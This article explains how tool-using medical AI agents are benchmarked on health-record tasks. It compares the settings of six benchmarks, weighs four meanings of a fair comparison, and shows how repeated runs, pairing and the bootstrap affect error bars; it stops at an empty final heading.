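# Fair comparison of tool-using medical AI agents: repeated runs, temperature, round limits, tool-result limits and F1 averaging

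## Tool-using medical agents and the settings of a test

A tool-using medical agent is a language model that works on a clinical task in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search of a patient's health record or a chest X-ray classifier, reads the result, and then either calls another tool or gives its answer. A medical chatbot, by contrast, usually answers from the question and what it learned in training. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from January 2022 to July 2026 and provisionally counted 557 medical studies of agents. Their broad definition also includes systems that plan, keep a memory or divide the work among several models. Most of the evidence they found comes from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient records and small panels of experts.

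A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers who test an agent on a benchmark must also decide how many times to ask each question, how long the agent may search and how much of each search result the model can read. These choices vary widely between studies and can change which model ranks first.

### One question, from instruction to answer

*AgentEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions about hospital stays. Each question gives the agent a patient's record up to some moment and asks for the diagnoses, or for the laboratory tests, procedures or other events that come next. One diagnosis question concerns a patient with a flare of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and has a cutoff of 17:47 on 7 March 2129 (the database's maintainers shift all dates to protect patients). *ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang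 and colleagues, 2026) reuses this question and hides the discharge summary, which names the disease, because it entered the record only at 18:19. The agent therefore has to work out the diagnosis from what the record held at 17:47.

A run at this question could go as follows. The question and the tools are real; the steps and findings are an illustration.

1. The model receives the instruction, the patient's number, the cut-off time and a description of each tool. Its first output is a call to the tool that loads the record.
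2. The next call asks how many entries each table of the record holds for the past week. The result is a short list: some laboratory results, a few prescriptions, two radiology reports.
3. The model calls for the radiology reports. One describes a thickened wall in the last stretch of the small bowel.
4. That finding suggests inflammatory bowel disease. The next calls search the laboratory results for signs of inflammation and the older prescriptions for drugs that doctors give against it, and both searches find something.
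5. The benchmark accepts only answers from a list of 283 diagnosis categories, and Crohn's disease has no category of its own. A search of the list by meaning returns "regional enteritis and ulcerative colitis".
6. The model calls a tool named "finish" and hands over its list of diagnoses: that category, anaemia, and whatever else the record supported.

The full list of diagnoses matters as much as the main disease. In the part of AgentEHR that covers common conditions, the correct answer to a diagnosis question includes an average of 12 categories.

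A run is one complete attempt of this kind. A round is one model call, together with the tool calls it makes and their results. In Wu and colleagues' formula for this loop, the model at step k receives the question x and the history h = (a₁, o₁), …, (aₖ₋₁, oₖ₋₁), where each a is an earlier action and each o is its result. The model then draws its next action aₖ from a probability distribution that depends on x and h. It has no other access to the patient, so it cannot use a fact that no query has fetched.

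This makes the order of the queries important. Wu and colleagues print a real run in which the agent had to predict the patient's next medication. The first round of queries returned an anticoagulant the patient had taken before and a pending order for a CT scan. The agent then asked for the scan report, found a large bleed inside the skull, and predicted the drug that reverses the anticoagulant. A variant that had to send all its queries at once never asked for the report and predicted the anticoagulant, which is the wrong drug for a patient with a bleed.

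Some agents also write to the record. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between family doctors and specialists, in which the agent has to order tests, prescribe drugs and save a written plan. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol. It began with six searches (personal details, diagnoses, medications, laboratory results, vital signs and social history), then ran narrower ones, several of which returned nothing. It then mistook the secondary form of the disease for the primary one and recommended a drug that the secondary form does not require. It also included an urgent referral to a cardiologist in its plan but never created the order.

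### The harness and the context window

The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the program around the model. It gives the model its instruction and the tool descriptions, carries out the tool calls, returns the results, enforces the limits and stops the run. Liu and colleagues wrote theirs in about 300 lines of Python and used it for every model, so that differences in score would come from the models. When a tool fails, their harness sends the error to the model as a message so the model can correct the call. It ends a run early if the same call returns the same result five times in a row, or if 15 steps pass without a new query.

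A harness also sets the form a model's replies must take. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) accepted only a request to read from the record, a request to write to it, or a command to finish, with no other text around it. Invalid replies counted as failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, gave an invalid reply in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped a request in code formatting.

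Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, averaging about four characters in ordinary English. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at one call. In the simplest loop, the whole history goes back to the model in every round, so the text grows with each result and can fill the window. Health records can be too long to fit in the window at all. Of the 1,800 text-only questions that Wu and colleagues used, 520 concern patients whose records up to the cut-off exceed 250,000 tokens. More than half of the 1,800 records would not fit into a 100,000-token window with room left for the model's reasoning and answer. An agent avoids this problem by fetching only parts of the record.

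### Where the records come from

In some benchmarks, the agent accesses patient records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health information that most commercial makers of record systems support. FHIR divides a record into resources of fixed types. A Patient resource holds personal details, a Condition holds a diagnosis, an Observation holds a laboratory result or vital sign, and a MedicationRequest holds a prescription. A program reads resources with a GET request and creates new ones with a POST request. One question in the benchmark of Jiang and colleagues asks for the record number of a patient with a given name and date of birth. The agent sends a GET request for Patient resources with that name and date, receives data that includes the record number, and returns the number as its answer. The benchmark has 300 tasks involving 100 patients,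 whose records contain some 785,000 entries in total. Both this benchmark and PhysicianBench use de-identified records from Stanford.

Other benchmarks let the agent search database tables directly, with ready-made tools or with queries in SQL, the standard database language. The tables usually come from MIMIC, a family of research databases. *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses all of the current version, MIMIC-IV, which holds more than 500 million entries on 365,000 patients in 31 tables. Its records come from routine care at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Researchers must complete a training course and sign a data use agreement before they can use the records, and they may not pass them on. Liao and colleagues used MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Wu and colleagues combined MIMIC-IV with MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays.

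### Closed and open models

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the owner's service. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models are closed. Anyone can download an open model's weights and run them on suitable hardware. Qwen, GLM and Kimi, all from Chinese developers, are open models.

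Published tables do not always agree on which models are open and which are proprietary. Liu and colleagues list MiniMax M2.7 as proprietary, while Wu and colleagues list it as open-source. Testers also do not always run open models on their own machines. Wu and colleagues sent their questions to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 through the same gateway to outside providers that they used for the closed models. They hosted only two models themselves, a small Qwen model and a version of it that they had trained further on ClinSeekAgent runs.

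### ClinSeekAgent and its settings

Wu and colleagues introduced ClinSeekAgent, a harness with 22 tools, in May 2026 and have since revised it. Sixteen of the tools work on the health record. They list tables and columns, fetch entries by time, keyword or value, run SQL queries, look up permitted answers, save intermediate reasoning and submit the final answer. The other six work on chest X-rays and can, for instance, estimate the probability of each of 18 abnormalities or draft a radiology report. The agent must load the record first but can then use the tools in any order.

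Wu and colleagues ran it on three sets of questions:

- ClinSeek-Bench-Text has 1,800 questions, 40 from each of 45 subtasks of an older benchmark called EHR-Bench. In 720 of them the agent predicts a risk with a yes or no, such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days. In the other 1,080 it predicts what happens next: diagnoses, medications, orders, the next ward.
- ClinSeek-Bench-MM has 989 questions that pair the record with chest X-rays. Some ask what an image shows or how it differs from an earlier one, others whether a patient in intensive care will die or which conditions the patient has.
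- From AgentEHR they took 500 questions, 100 for each of five tasks, and used them to compare five closed models with eight open ones.

The first two sets are used to compare two modes of answering the same question. In the first mode, Curated Input, the model receives a single prompt containing evidence selected in advance for the original benchmark. For the text questions, this evidence consists of up to 100 events from the previous 24 hours. In the second mode, the model receives the patient's number, the cut-off time and the tools, and has to find the evidence itself.

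Both modes use the same filtered view of the record, which contains only what was available at the cut-off. Wu and colleagues built this filter because the original benchmarks selected entries by the time of the clinical event, and the paperwork often comes later. In one EHR-Bench question about death in hospital, the original input included a discharge summary that recorded the death but was not stored until the day after the patient died. With the filter, both modes give the model access to the same evidence but deliver it differently. The agent mode scored about two points higher for both main models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

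An appendix gives the settings in full:

| Setting | Value in ClinSeekAgent |
|---|---|
| Reasoning budget | 4,096 tokens for Claude models; effort level "high" for GPT-5.6; the model's own reasoning mode for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 |
| Temperature | 0 where the service accepts it; Claude and GPT-5.6 do not accept a value while reasoning is on |
| Output per model call | At most 8,192 tokens |
| Round budget | 200 |
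| Runs per question | 1 |
| Tools | 16 for text questions, 22 for questions with images |
| Tool-result length limit | 100,000 characters |
| Context window for Curated Input | 100,000 tokens |
| Images per question | At most 4, longest edge 1,568 pixels |
| End of a run | The model calls "finish" or reaches the round budget |
| Metric | Mean sample-wise F1, with a 95% confidence interval |

The reasoning budget limits how much text a model may write to itself before it answers or acts. Wu and colleagues set it as a number of tokens for one family of models and as a named level for another, and the two cannot be converted into each other. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next token; at 0 it always takes the most likely one. The entry "0 where the service accepts it" applies to neither of the two main models. Among the five models that Wu and colleagues tested in both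 modes, only GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 belong to families that could accept a temperature of 0.

The output limit of 8,192 tokens covers reasoning as well as the answer, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 often used it up on reasoning before answering. As an exception, Wu and colleagues gave these two models one more round on every such question, in which the harness replayed the conversation and asked for an answer from the evidence already in it.

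F1 measures how well a list of answers matches the correct list. Precision, P, is the share of the agent's answers that are correct. Recall, R, is the share of the correct answers that the agent found. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Suppose an agent names five diagnoses and three of them are among the six in the record. Then P is 3/5, R is 3/6, and F1 is about 0.55. Wu and colleagues use sample-wise F1, which means they compute F1 for each question and then average over the questions. An empty answer scores 0. A single answer to a yes-or-no question scores either 1 or 0, so the average over such questions is the same as accuracy.

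The two question sets use different rules for matching answers. For text questions, the harness compares names after standardizing spacing and capitalization. For image questions with a single correct answer, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges whether the answer means the same as the correct one. For image questions with several correct answers, software assigns each of the tested model's phrases to the permitted label closest in meaning, provided the two are similar enough.

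### The same settings in six benchmarks

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 pregnancies, written from the Chinese-language records of one hospital. In most of its tests, the model reads the record directly. The row below describes the paper's other setup, an agent that searches the record, tested with three open Qwen models.

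| Benchmark | Runs per question | Temperature | Round budget | Tool-result length limit | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench, Jiang and colleagues | 1 | 0, except for the model o3-mini | 8 | Not stated; the raw result goes back to the model | Share of tasks solved (pass@1) |
| AgentEHR, Liao and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | 100 | Not stated; context capped at 64,000 tokens | F1 per question |
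| EHR-Complex, Qiao and colleagues | Not stated for the full test; 4 on a 20% subsample | 0; 0.6 for one analysis of the subsample | 50 | Not stated | Exact match with the correct answer |
| PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues | 3 | The provider's default | 100 | 10,000 characters | pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 |
| ObGynLongBench, Xiang and colleagues | Not stated | The value recommended for each model | 20, then an order to answer | 5 to 10 passages per search, each up to 10,000 characters | Multiple-choice accuracy |
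| ClinSeekAgent, Wu and colleagues | 1 | 0 where accepted | 200 | 100,000 characters | Mean sample-wise F1 |

No two rows of the table have the same settings. The largest round limit is 25 times the smallest. ClinSeekAgent lets the model see ten times as much of a single tool result as PhysicianBench does, and three of the six papers state no limit on tool results. Some of the differences come from the tasks. Jiang and colleagues chose 8 rounds because their tasks take only a few steps, whereas Liu and colleagues' tasks take 27 tool calls on average. But AgentEHR and ClinSeekAgent draw their questions from many of the same sources and share most of their tools, and one still allows twice as many rounds as the other.

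Two of the six papers do not state the number of runs, and a third paper states it only for a subsample. Wu and colleagues ran each question once, then repeated both modes four more times on their text and image sets with one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Liu and colleagues ran every question several times with every model, and their three metrics depend on these repeated runs. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in a single run. Pass@3 is the probability that at least one of three runs succeeds, and pass^3 is the probability that all three do. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose pass@1 alone, arguing that a clinic has little tolerance for a failed first attempt.

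Studies also differ in their reasoning budgets. Liu and colleagues set reasoning effort to high for every model that offers the setting. Xiang and colleagues switched reasoning off for the models they ran themselves, because it often overflowed the context window, and left the commercial models at their default setting.

Equal numbers of rounds in the table can involve different amounts of work because the papers count rounds differently. A round in MedAgentBench contains exactly one request, so an agent can send at most seven before it has to finish. A turn in EHR-Complex likewise contains one attempt to run a query or a program. In PhysicianBench, a model may send several tool calls in one step, so 100 steps can include far more than 100 searches.

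## What a fair comparison could mean

Even if every study counted rounds in the same way, it is not obvious that equal settings are what a fair comparison needs. "Fair" can have at least four meanings here, and each answers a different question:

- Identical settings for all: which model scores higher under this particular set of conditions?
- Each system at its own best settings: which system scores higher once someone has tuned it?
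- Equal cost or computing: which system achieves more for the same expense?
- The conditions of the clinic: which system would do better in the place that plans to use it?

### Models and systems

A system here means a model together with its harness. The question about identical settings concerns models, while the other three concern systems because tuning, cost and clinical use all involve the harness.

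Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, measured how much each part contributes to scores on medical work. They ran five open models in five harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenClaw, Hermes and ZeroClaw. The 107 tasks covered clinical calculations, questions about long patient histories, data work such as finding clinical trials for a patient, and hospital administration in a web browser. Every combination ran three times, for 8,025 runs in all. For each kind of task, they split the average score y of model m in harness h into several parts:

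y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the average over all models, harnesses and repetitions. The term αₘ is model m's average minus μ, and βₕ is harness h's average minus μ. The term γₘₕ is what pairing the two adds or takes away beyond these two effects, and ε is the variation between repetitions.

A harness that adds five points to every model has a high β but leaves the order of the models unchanged. Apart from chance, only the pairing term γ can reverse the order of two models from one harness to another. On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the pairing for 12% and repetition for 18%.

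### Identical settings for all

The argument for giving every model the same harness and settings has four steps:

1. A score depends on the model, the harness, the other settings and chance.
2. When every model runs in the same harness with the same settings, these contribute equally to every score.
3. Repeated runs average out chance.
4. Any difference that remains comes from the models.

Liu and colleagues designed the PhysicianBench harness on this reasoning. They avoided ready-made agent software, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangChain and Claude Code, so that no model would benefit from a harness made for it. They also kept the standing instructions short to avoid steering the models. Even so, applying the same rule to every model does not always produce the same setting. For example, the models run at the default temperature, which can differ between providers. Reasoning budgets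 raise a similar problem.

The second step is the weakest. It assumes that γ is close to zero, so that a shared harness helps or hinders all models equally. Wang and colleagues found exceptions when they built a harness and switched off one feature at a time. Without the planning tool, the open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped much earlier on browser tasks. Its median number of rounds fell from 176.5 to 63, and its score fell by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of another open model, Qwen3.6, did not change. Leaving out the planning tool for both models would therefore have widened the gap between their scores, even though both were tested in the same way.

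A shared harness can also handle so much of the task that the choice of model hardly affects the result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. In one test with this harness, seven models submitted identical data. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, a script with no language model scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for two leading models.

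The team then left these decisions to the models and scored the submitted records against the correct ones. Eight models' average F1 scores now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two open models. One of those two, Llama 3.3 70B, could fetch most of the records when the harness handled the final file, but submitted an empty list when it had to write out the records itself. A harness that leaves everything to the model is therefore not neutral either, because in this case the score also depended on whether the model could copy out a long list.

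### How often a new harness changes the order

The medical evidence is mixed. On 23 questions about long patient histories, Wang and colleagues report these average scores for their three main models:

| Harness | Gemma4 | Qwen3.6 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroClaw | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| OpenClaw | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Hermes | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Codex | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Code | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

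Qwen3.6 leads in every harness. Gemma4 beats GPT-OSS-120B in three harnesses and loses to it in Hermes and Claude Code. Those two losses are no larger than the spread between repetitions, so chance could explain them.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well harnesses agree on the order of models in nine benchmarks, none of them medical. The tasks include programming, web browsing and customer service. The data come from a public collection, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and cover 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 harnesses. For two harnesses and the same n tasks, they define agreement as

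(M + T/n) / (M + T/n + P + E/n)

M is the variance between models that persists across harnesses. T is the variance from different models finding different tasks hard. P is the variance from particular pairings of model and harness, and E is the remaining variation. As n grows, the formula approaches M/(M + P). If P equals M, agreement approaches 0.5 however many tasks the benchmark has.

The estimates ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the computations of published research. Both estimates are uncertain because the data contain only two or three harnesses per benchmark. Even so, the intervals do not overlap, which suggests that agreement depends on the benchmark.

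Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks complete systems and, separately, the models inside them, on a scale where 1 means no error. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for systems but 0.148 to 0.841 for models. More tasks would not close this gap. On Online-Mind2Web, an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking from 0.148 to 0.153.

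Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, go further and argue that the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. They gave three models 100 programming tasks in three harnesses, with two runs for each combination. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one condensed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The models solved these percentages of the tasks:

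| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model comes first in each harness. In six of the nine possible choices of two models and two harnesses, the model that ranks higher in one harness ranks lower in the other. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

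Three of the six reversals depend on a gap of only half a percentage point, which is one run in 200. A high ratio was likely because the models had similar scores on a public leaderboard, while the harnesses differed greatly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues do not claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. In the medical data of Wang and colleagues, the same ratio lay between 0.18 and 0.64, depending on the kind of task, so the model mattered more. The ratio was 0.64 for questions about patient histories, but it rose to 1.45 with only the three models in the table above. Whether the model or the harness matters more thus depends on which models and harnesses a study includes.

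In other tests outside medicine, model rankings also reversed when the harness changed. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax on 45 programming tasks in the Codex harness, but MiniMax led in OpenCode. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on difficult command-line tasks in the OpenHands harness but lost to GPT in three other harnesses, in one case by 30 points.

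There is also evidence that a shortened benchmark can preserve the ranking of agents in a new harness. In one test, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) chose tasks based on results in some harnesses, then ranked agents in a harness not used to choose them. With the best selection method for each of seven benchmarks, the short version put about 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full version. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. Predictions of the actual scores were much less accurate.

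This is indirect support, because Ndzomga compared a short test with a full test in the same harness and did not check whether the models keep their order when the harness changes. For Online-Mind2Web, Ndzomga's short version reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of about 0.91, while Hardy and colleagues estimated an agreement between harnesses of only 0.151. Both results can be right, because a short test can reproduce the full test's ranking in a new harness even if that ranking differs from the one in the old harness.

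*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) directly tests whether the harness changes how models rank on long AI research tasks. It compares Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code with all three in Claude Code, with each in its developer's own harness, and with all three in OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order each time, whether by their average over three runs or by their best run. With only three models, though, there were few chances for the order to change.

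A comparison in one shared harness therefore ranks models by how they perform in that harness, and the ranking may not hold in others. Checking whether it does requires at least a second harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend testing at least two models, each in at least two harnesses.

### Each system at its own best settings

The same evidence can also be used to argue for tuning. A shared harness can hold a model back and make a system look worse than it would be in use, where users can choose a harness that suits their model. Running each system at its best settings removes this handicap, so the scores show what each can achieve.

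The choice of harness can make a large difference to the size of a lead. In the table of patient-history scores, Qwen3.6 leads GPT-OSS-120B by 0.31 when both run in ZeroClaw, but by 0.06 when each runs in its best harness.

The weakest premise is that testers can find each system's best settings. They can't safely assume that a model works best in its developer's own harness. *Finding the Right Fit* covers 66 configurations on three sets of tasks. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two sets but trailed OpenHands on the third, and Codex never gave GPT its highest score.

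Trying several harnesses and keeping the highest score is also a problem, because that score is partly luck. Wang and colleagues compared the best and second-best harness for 20 combinations of model and task type, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. A tester can reduce the problem by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, uses such held-out tasks to measure how much a model gains from a harness chosen for it.

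The harness is also only one of many things to tune, and the settings that matter most differ between models. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, asked agents to find and operate specialized scientific models, such as one that predicts how RNA folds. They varied five things:

- the information in the instructions, from nothing extra to a full recipe
- whether the agent reasoned in writing and kept that reasoning
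- how firmly the instructions told it to check its answer
- the time limit, from 5 to 20 minutes
- the size of the model, from the smallest to the largest of three Qwen models

This gave 432 configurations, each run five times on each of four tasks. The comparison of effects covers the three tasks where the specialized model beats the language model. Information had the largest effect on all three, ahead of model size.

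When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Qwen, the time limit had the largest effect. A team that tuned its setup on Qwen would have good reason to write better instructions, but could still give Claude too little time. Comparing systems at their "own best settings" is therefore fair only if testers put similar effort into tuning each one. Developers who compare their own system with a rival's have little reason to tune the rival's as carefully.

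### Equal cost or computing

A fair comparison could mean comparing agents at the same cost, so that extra spending can't explain a higher score. Hospitals and researchers have limited budgets, and an agent can often score higher when more money is spent on it, for instance on extra searches, longer reasoning or a more expensive model. If one agent costs ten times as much to run as another, its higher score may only reflect that difference.

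In the data Ndzomga collected for a set of programming tasks, the cost of a single task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32.00 with Claude Opus 4.1, a factor of 400.

The weakest premise of this argument is that cost has a single measure. Comparing systems by money, tokens, time or number of tool calls can give different answers. Wiedmann and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 made fewer than half as many tool calls as the largest Qwen model but cost more at list prices. Prices also change, so a comparison at equal price can go out of date even if neither system changes. Hospitals that run an open model on hardware they already own face different costs from those that pay per token.

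Token use is also only loosely related to score. Wang and colleagues recorded how many tokens each pairing used. On browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B used 0.1 million tokens per run in Codex and scored 0, while in Claude Code it used 4.1 million and scored 0.26. Gemma4 used 20 million in Codex and 9.7 million in Claude Code but scored almost the same, 0.11 and 0.10.

Some tokens were wasted because the model called tools in a way the harness did not accept. In one version of their own harness, Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function. After finding a tool, Qwen3.6 called it by name, but the harness accepted calls only through a separate command. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on calculation tasks, and Qwen3.6 used three times as many tokens for the same score.

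Wiedmann and colleagues found that a longer time limit let more runs of the small and medium Qwen models finish but lowered the average score of the finished runs. For the large model, both figures rose. An equal budget can therefore help one system and do nothing for another, so a comparison at one budget does not show what would happen at a different one.

### The conditions of the clinic

People test medical agents mainly to learn how they would perform in patient care. That performance depends on the local records, the tools, the time available and the staff who work with the agent. A test under those conditions should therefore predict performance better than a test under artificial conditions that are the same for every agent. The realistic test may give one agent more tools or time than another if the clinic would do the same.

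On this view, separating the model from the harness makes little sense, because no hospital will use a model without a harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this for deployment decisions, but they reply that many readers treat benchmark scores as rankings of models, and such rankings require separating out the model's own contribution.

The weakest premise is that a test can reproduce the clinic. PhysicianBench shows how close a careful attempt can get. It uses real consultations and a standard record interface, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed its tasks.

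But Liu and colleagues also changed the records to protect patients. They shifted laboratory values, removed some diagnoses and medications, added others that were plausible but irrelevant, and had a language model rewrite the clinical notes. The agent cannot consult a doctor or look at images. Liu and colleagues aim to include work with doctors, images and more kinds of hospital care in future versions.

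Even a test that reproduced one clinic perfectly would rank the agents only for that clinic. The ranking could differ in a hospital with other software, shorter notes or a strict time limit. Time limits can matter a lot. In MedicalHarness, 50 of the 96 runs on calculation tasks with Qwen3.6 in ZeroClaw reached the one-hour limit.

### An example in which two agents swap places

Suppose a hospital tests two agents on 100 questions about patient records. Both use the same harness but run on different models. For simplicity, every round costs 4 cents for Agent A and half a cent for Agent B. All the numbers are invented.

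| Condition | Agent A solves | Agent B solves |
|---|---|---|
| Identical settings: up to 50 rounds each | 62 (at most $2.00 per question) | 55 (at most $0.25 per question) |
| Equal cost: up to $0.50 per question | 41 (up to 12 rounds) | 58 (up to 100 rounds) |
| Equal cost: up to $2.00 per question | 62 (up to 50 rounds) | 60 (up to 400 rounds) |

Agent A wins by seven questions when both agents run with identical settings. If each agent can instead spend up to 50 cents per question, Agent B wins by 17, because Agent A has to stop after 12 rounds, often before it has found the evidence.

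Both results are correct. The first shows which agent solves more questions when both may search for 50 rounds, and the second shows which solves more at 50 cents per question. A specialist who wants help with a few difficult cases a week can afford $2.00 per question and has reason to choose Agent A. A hospital that wants to check every admission may have only 50 cents per patient, and Agent B would serve it better. An equal-cost comparison also needs to state the amount, because at $2.00 per question Agent A is ahead again by two questions, as the last row shows.

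## How far a score moves when the test is run again

At $2.00 per question, Agent A in the example above beats Agent B by 62 questions to 60. A lead that small could easily disappear. Agent A might solve three fewer questions if the hospital ran the same test again, or Agent B might do better on a different set of 100 patients.

An average score has two sources of error. One is the choice of questions. A benchmark contains a few hundred of the many questions its makers could have asked, and these may happen to be easier for a given agent than the rest. The other is chance within each run, because an agent can solve a question in one run and fail it in the next. Averaging repeated runs reduces the error from chance but not the error from the choice of questions.

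### The variance of an average score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. For a given agent, each question has a true score, which is the average the agent would reach over endless runs. B is the variance of these true scores between questions. W is the variance of the score from run to run within a question, averaged over all questions. With n questions and m runs of each, the variance of the average score is

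B/n + W/(nm)

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the average score. It measures how far the average score typically lies from the score the agent would get over the whole pool. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between questions and 0.20 within a question. Then B is 0.09 and W is 0.04. For 500 questions, the standard error is:

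- with one run of each: √(0.09/500 + 0.04/500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points out of 100
- with five runs of each: √(0.09/500 + 0.04/2,500) = 0.014, or 1.4 points
- with unlimited runs of each: √(0.09/500) = 0.013, or 1.3 points

Running each question five times takes five times as much compute as running it once and reduces the error by only 0.2 points. Using the same 2,500 runs on 2,500 different questions would reduce the error to 0.7 points. Repeating runs cannot substitute for adding questions, because the term B/n does not depend on m.

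The benefit of repeated runs depends on the ratio of W to B. In Miller's example, the true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each answer is either right or wrong. W is then twice B, and four runs halve the variance compared with a single run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the ratio for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, which left little random variation to average out. However, these models wrote each program in a single step, and agents that work over many rounds can vary more.

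If a reader cares only about the exact questions in the benchmark, B drops out and the standard error is √(W/(nm)), which in the example is 0.9 points with one run and 0.4 with five. A "±" calculated from the totals of repeated runs measures only this part of the error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that it leaves out the error from the choice of questions. Suppose one model always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and another always gets the same 52 right. The totals never change, so the "±" is zero. But another 100 questions could easily produce a different winner, because the choice of questions alone gives each total a standard deviation of about 5.

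Researchers sometimes mistakenly treat 500 questions with five runs each as 2,500 independent results. In Zhou and colleagues' data, this made the interval about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

Questions about the same patient cause a similar problem, because an agent that misreads the record may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions are about the same passage. ObGynLongBench may need the same correction, because it has 1,500 questions about 976 pregnancies.

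### Pairing two agents on the same questions

Comparing two agents requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. If the agents answer separate sets of questions, the variances of their scores add. If they answer the same questions, part of the error cancels, because a question hard for one agent is usually hard for the other. Miller shows that pairing the scores question by question lowers the variance of the difference by 2C/n, where C is the covariance of the two agents' true scores and n is the number of questions.

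Suppose both agents have the B and W of the example and their true scores have a correlation of 0.8. Then C is 0.072, and the standard errors in points are:

| Quantity | One run per question | Five runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Score of one agent | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Difference, separate sets of questions | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Difference, same questions, paired | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Repeated runs help most when two models are compared on the same questions. Pairing their scores by question removes much of the variance between questions but none of the variance between repeated answers to the same question, so this second kind makes up a larger share of the remaining error. Wang found this pattern in most of the benchmarks examined. In one example, two training runs that started from the same model were compared on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The difference between them was 1.7 standard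 errors from zero with one answer per task, and 3.5 standard errors after averaging over five successive versions from each training run. The advice to prefer new questions over repeats applies more strongly to a single score than to a comparison.

Wang also gives a rule of thumb for published tables in which every answer is right or wrong and each agent ran once. The standard error of a paired difference is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of questions solved. If two agents each solve about 70% of 300 questions, this comes to 2.6 points, so a lead of less than about 5 points could be chance.

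The paired bootstrap estimates the error from the data, without a formula for the variance. It also works for scores such as F1 that lie between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues use it for all their comparisons:

1. For each question, average each agent's scores over its runs and subtract one average from the other.
2. Draw n questions at random from the n in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions come up several times and others not at all.
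3. Average the differences for the questions drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Wu and colleagues do so 4,000 times.
5. Sort the results and take the range that holds the middle 95%.

If this range excludes zero, the lead is larger than chance would normally produce. The method works even with one run per question, because the differences already include the random variation within that run. But one run per question isn't enough to separate the error due to that variation from the error due to the questions.

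### Repeated runs of coding agents

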